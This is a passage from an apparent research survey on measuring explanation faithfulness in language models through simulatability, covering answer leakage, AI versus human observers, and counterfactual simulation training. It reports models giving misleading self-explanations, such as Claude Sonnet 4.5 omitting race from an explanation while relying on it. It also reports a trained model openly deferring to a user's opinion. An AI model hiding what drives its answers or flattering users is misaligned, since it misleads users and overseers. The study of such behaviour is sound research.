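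Across the income data, misleading explanations were more common when the related record differed in education or occupation, which suggests that models struggle to describe how they use the features most relevant to the task. They were not more common when the record differed in race, sex or age, where a model might have a reason to hide a bias. Some individual cases do fit the idea of a hidden bias. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left race and marital status out of an explanation of an income prediction, then changed the prediction when those features were changed.

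### Answer leakage

An explanation can help an observer predict the model's answer by giving that answer away. This is clearest in an older version of the test, where the observer predicts the model's answer to the same input that the explanation is about. For example, an observer who reads "There cannot be both five and ten children" can probably guess from that sentence alone that the answer is "contradiction". *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) estimated that human explanations reveal the label about 97% of the time in e-SNLI and about 85% in CoS-E.

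The paper's remedy is to separate explanations that reveal the answer from those that do not, and give the two groups equal weight:

adjusted gain = ½ × (gain when the answer leaks + gain when it does not)

An explanation leaks if the observer can predict the answer from it without seeing the input. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that frequent leakage can overwhelm the adjustment. At the leakage rate in e-SNLI, half of the adjusted score would depend on 3% of the explanations.

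Asking about a related input removes this leak because the observer knows the first answer in both steps. But an explanation can still reveal the second answer, as the reasoning about the Office of Eastern Medicine did.

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) prevented both leaks by never showing the observer an explanation for the input it had to predict. The observer, GPT-4, saw ten questions with a model's answers and explanations, then predicted the model's answer to a new question of the same type. The questions covered topics such as moral dilemmas and hiring, where GPT-4 could not predict the answer by assuming the model would be objectively correct.

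One study compared two feature attribution methods (attention and integrated gradients) with self-explanations and counterfactual examples, on models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. None of the methods reliably helped GPT-4 predict a model's answers better than it could from ten example answers alone, though both models were weak by current standards.

### Whether an AI observer can stand in for a person

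A null result may mean only that the observer cannot use explanations. Mills and colleagues tested this by replacing the language model with a simple formula and describing the formula to GPT-4, the observer. GPT-4 could use a good explanation, since its prediction error fell from 0.54 without one to 0.30 with a vague description and 0.16 with the exact weights.

Ten paid participants also made predictions, for 40 hours each. On average, no type of explanation clearly helped them either. But on hiring decisions, self-explanations and attributions helped the participants and not GPT-4, so results from one can't be assumed to hold for the other. GPT-4 also predicted better than the participants on almost every topic.

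Another risk is that an AI observer answers the question itself instead of predicting what the model will answer. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested this with text classifiers and four observers of 8 billion to about 15 billion parameters. They chose texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so an observer that always gave the correct label would match the classifier only 50% of the time. On film reviews, the observers matched the classifier 45% to 53% of the time. Even without examples or explanations, they gave the correct label more than 90% of the time, which shows that they were judging the reviews themselves. Explicitly telling an observer to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse.

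Explanations made little difference under these conditions. LIME attributions produced a statistically significant gain for only one of the four observers, and free-text explanations produced one for none of them. Another language model wrote the free-text explanations, so this result does not cover self-explanations.

The researchers also hid the names of the classes so that the observers could not simply classify the texts. The best explanation was then one that only revealed which name belonged to which class, which is another case of answer leakage. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation in every comparison, along with difficult tasks and several observers. Their observers did not reason before predicting, and stronger observers might behave differently.

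The choice of observer also affects how attributions compare with self-explanations. When Hong and Roth replaced GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-R1, the gain from quoted sentences for Llama fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points, while the gain from reasoning fell from 24.0 to 17.9. The two observers made the same prediction 29% of the time after reading the same quoted sentences. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations raised accuracy by 11.9 points for the weakest observer, Qwen3-32B, and by 4.8 points for the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash. Neither study included human observers, so the gain for a person is unknown.

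### Correct predictions without the mechanism

Mills and colleagues argue that a faithful and complete explanation must be simulatable, because anyone who knew everything about how a model decides could predict what it will do. This argument holds only if the observer can follow the explanation, and it has little bearing on the short, incomplete explanations that people actually read. For example, "the word ten mattered" can be true without helping an observer predict the model's answer to a question about three children.

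Simulatability also doesn't guarantee that an explanation describes the model's computation, as Claude's claim to have carried the 1 showed. The swapped explanations showed this on a larger scale. A model that had no information about another model's computation could still write an explanation that predicted the other model's behaviour nearly as well as that model's own explanation did. A high gain is therefore good evidence that an explanation describes some regularity in the model's behaviour, but weak evidence about the process that produces that behaviour.

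### Training models to be predictable

If simulatability can measure explanations, developers can also train models to improve it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with models of up to 235 billion parameters. The method works as follows:

1. The model reasons in writing and answers a question, then answers a related question.
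2. An observer reads the first question, reasoning and answer, and predicts the second answer.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning until the observer gets it right, with up to ten attempts.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely.

In one version, the first question contains a hint, such as the user's opinion, and the related question is the same without it. The observer has to work out whether the hint changed the answer. Hase and Potts scored it with

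G-mean = √(hit rate × (1 − false alarm rate))

which is high only if the observer detects the hint's influence without often seeing influence where there was none. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On pairs of sentences from the corpus behind e-SNLI, the hit rate rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%.

In the other version, a language model wrote varied follow-up questions. Hase and Potts kept only those on which the observer and the model disagreed about the correct answer, so the observer could not succeed just by solving the problem. The gains were about two points. On two of four datasets, predictions improved just as much for an observer that saw the model's answers but not its reasoning. There, training had made the answers easier to predict but had not improved the explanations. A developer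 who measured only accuracy with the explanation would have missed this.

The training also taught models to report some influences and not others. Hints in favour of an answer and hints against one had similar effects on Qwen3-235B, changing 22% and 18% of its answers. Training raised the G-mean from 34% to 72% for hints in favour, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against. Training on hints also didn't improve predictions on the varied follow-up questions. This uneven reporting could mislead users, because someone who has often seen a model report following a hint may assume that any influence it doesn't report had no effect.

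The reward depends on whether the observer predicts correctly, so it can't distinguish an accurate account from an inaccurate one that still helps the observer predict. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last doughnut and says they think it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion in its reasoning, then judged the act rude but acceptable without stating that the opinion had influenced it. After training, it argued that the act was wrong and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." An observer can now correctly predict that the model would have condemned the act if the user had given no opinion. But in the rewriting step, the model had been told to state the hint's influence outright, so the sentence may be a learned formula. Researchers would have to look inside the model to find out whether it judges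 the act first and then defers to the user.
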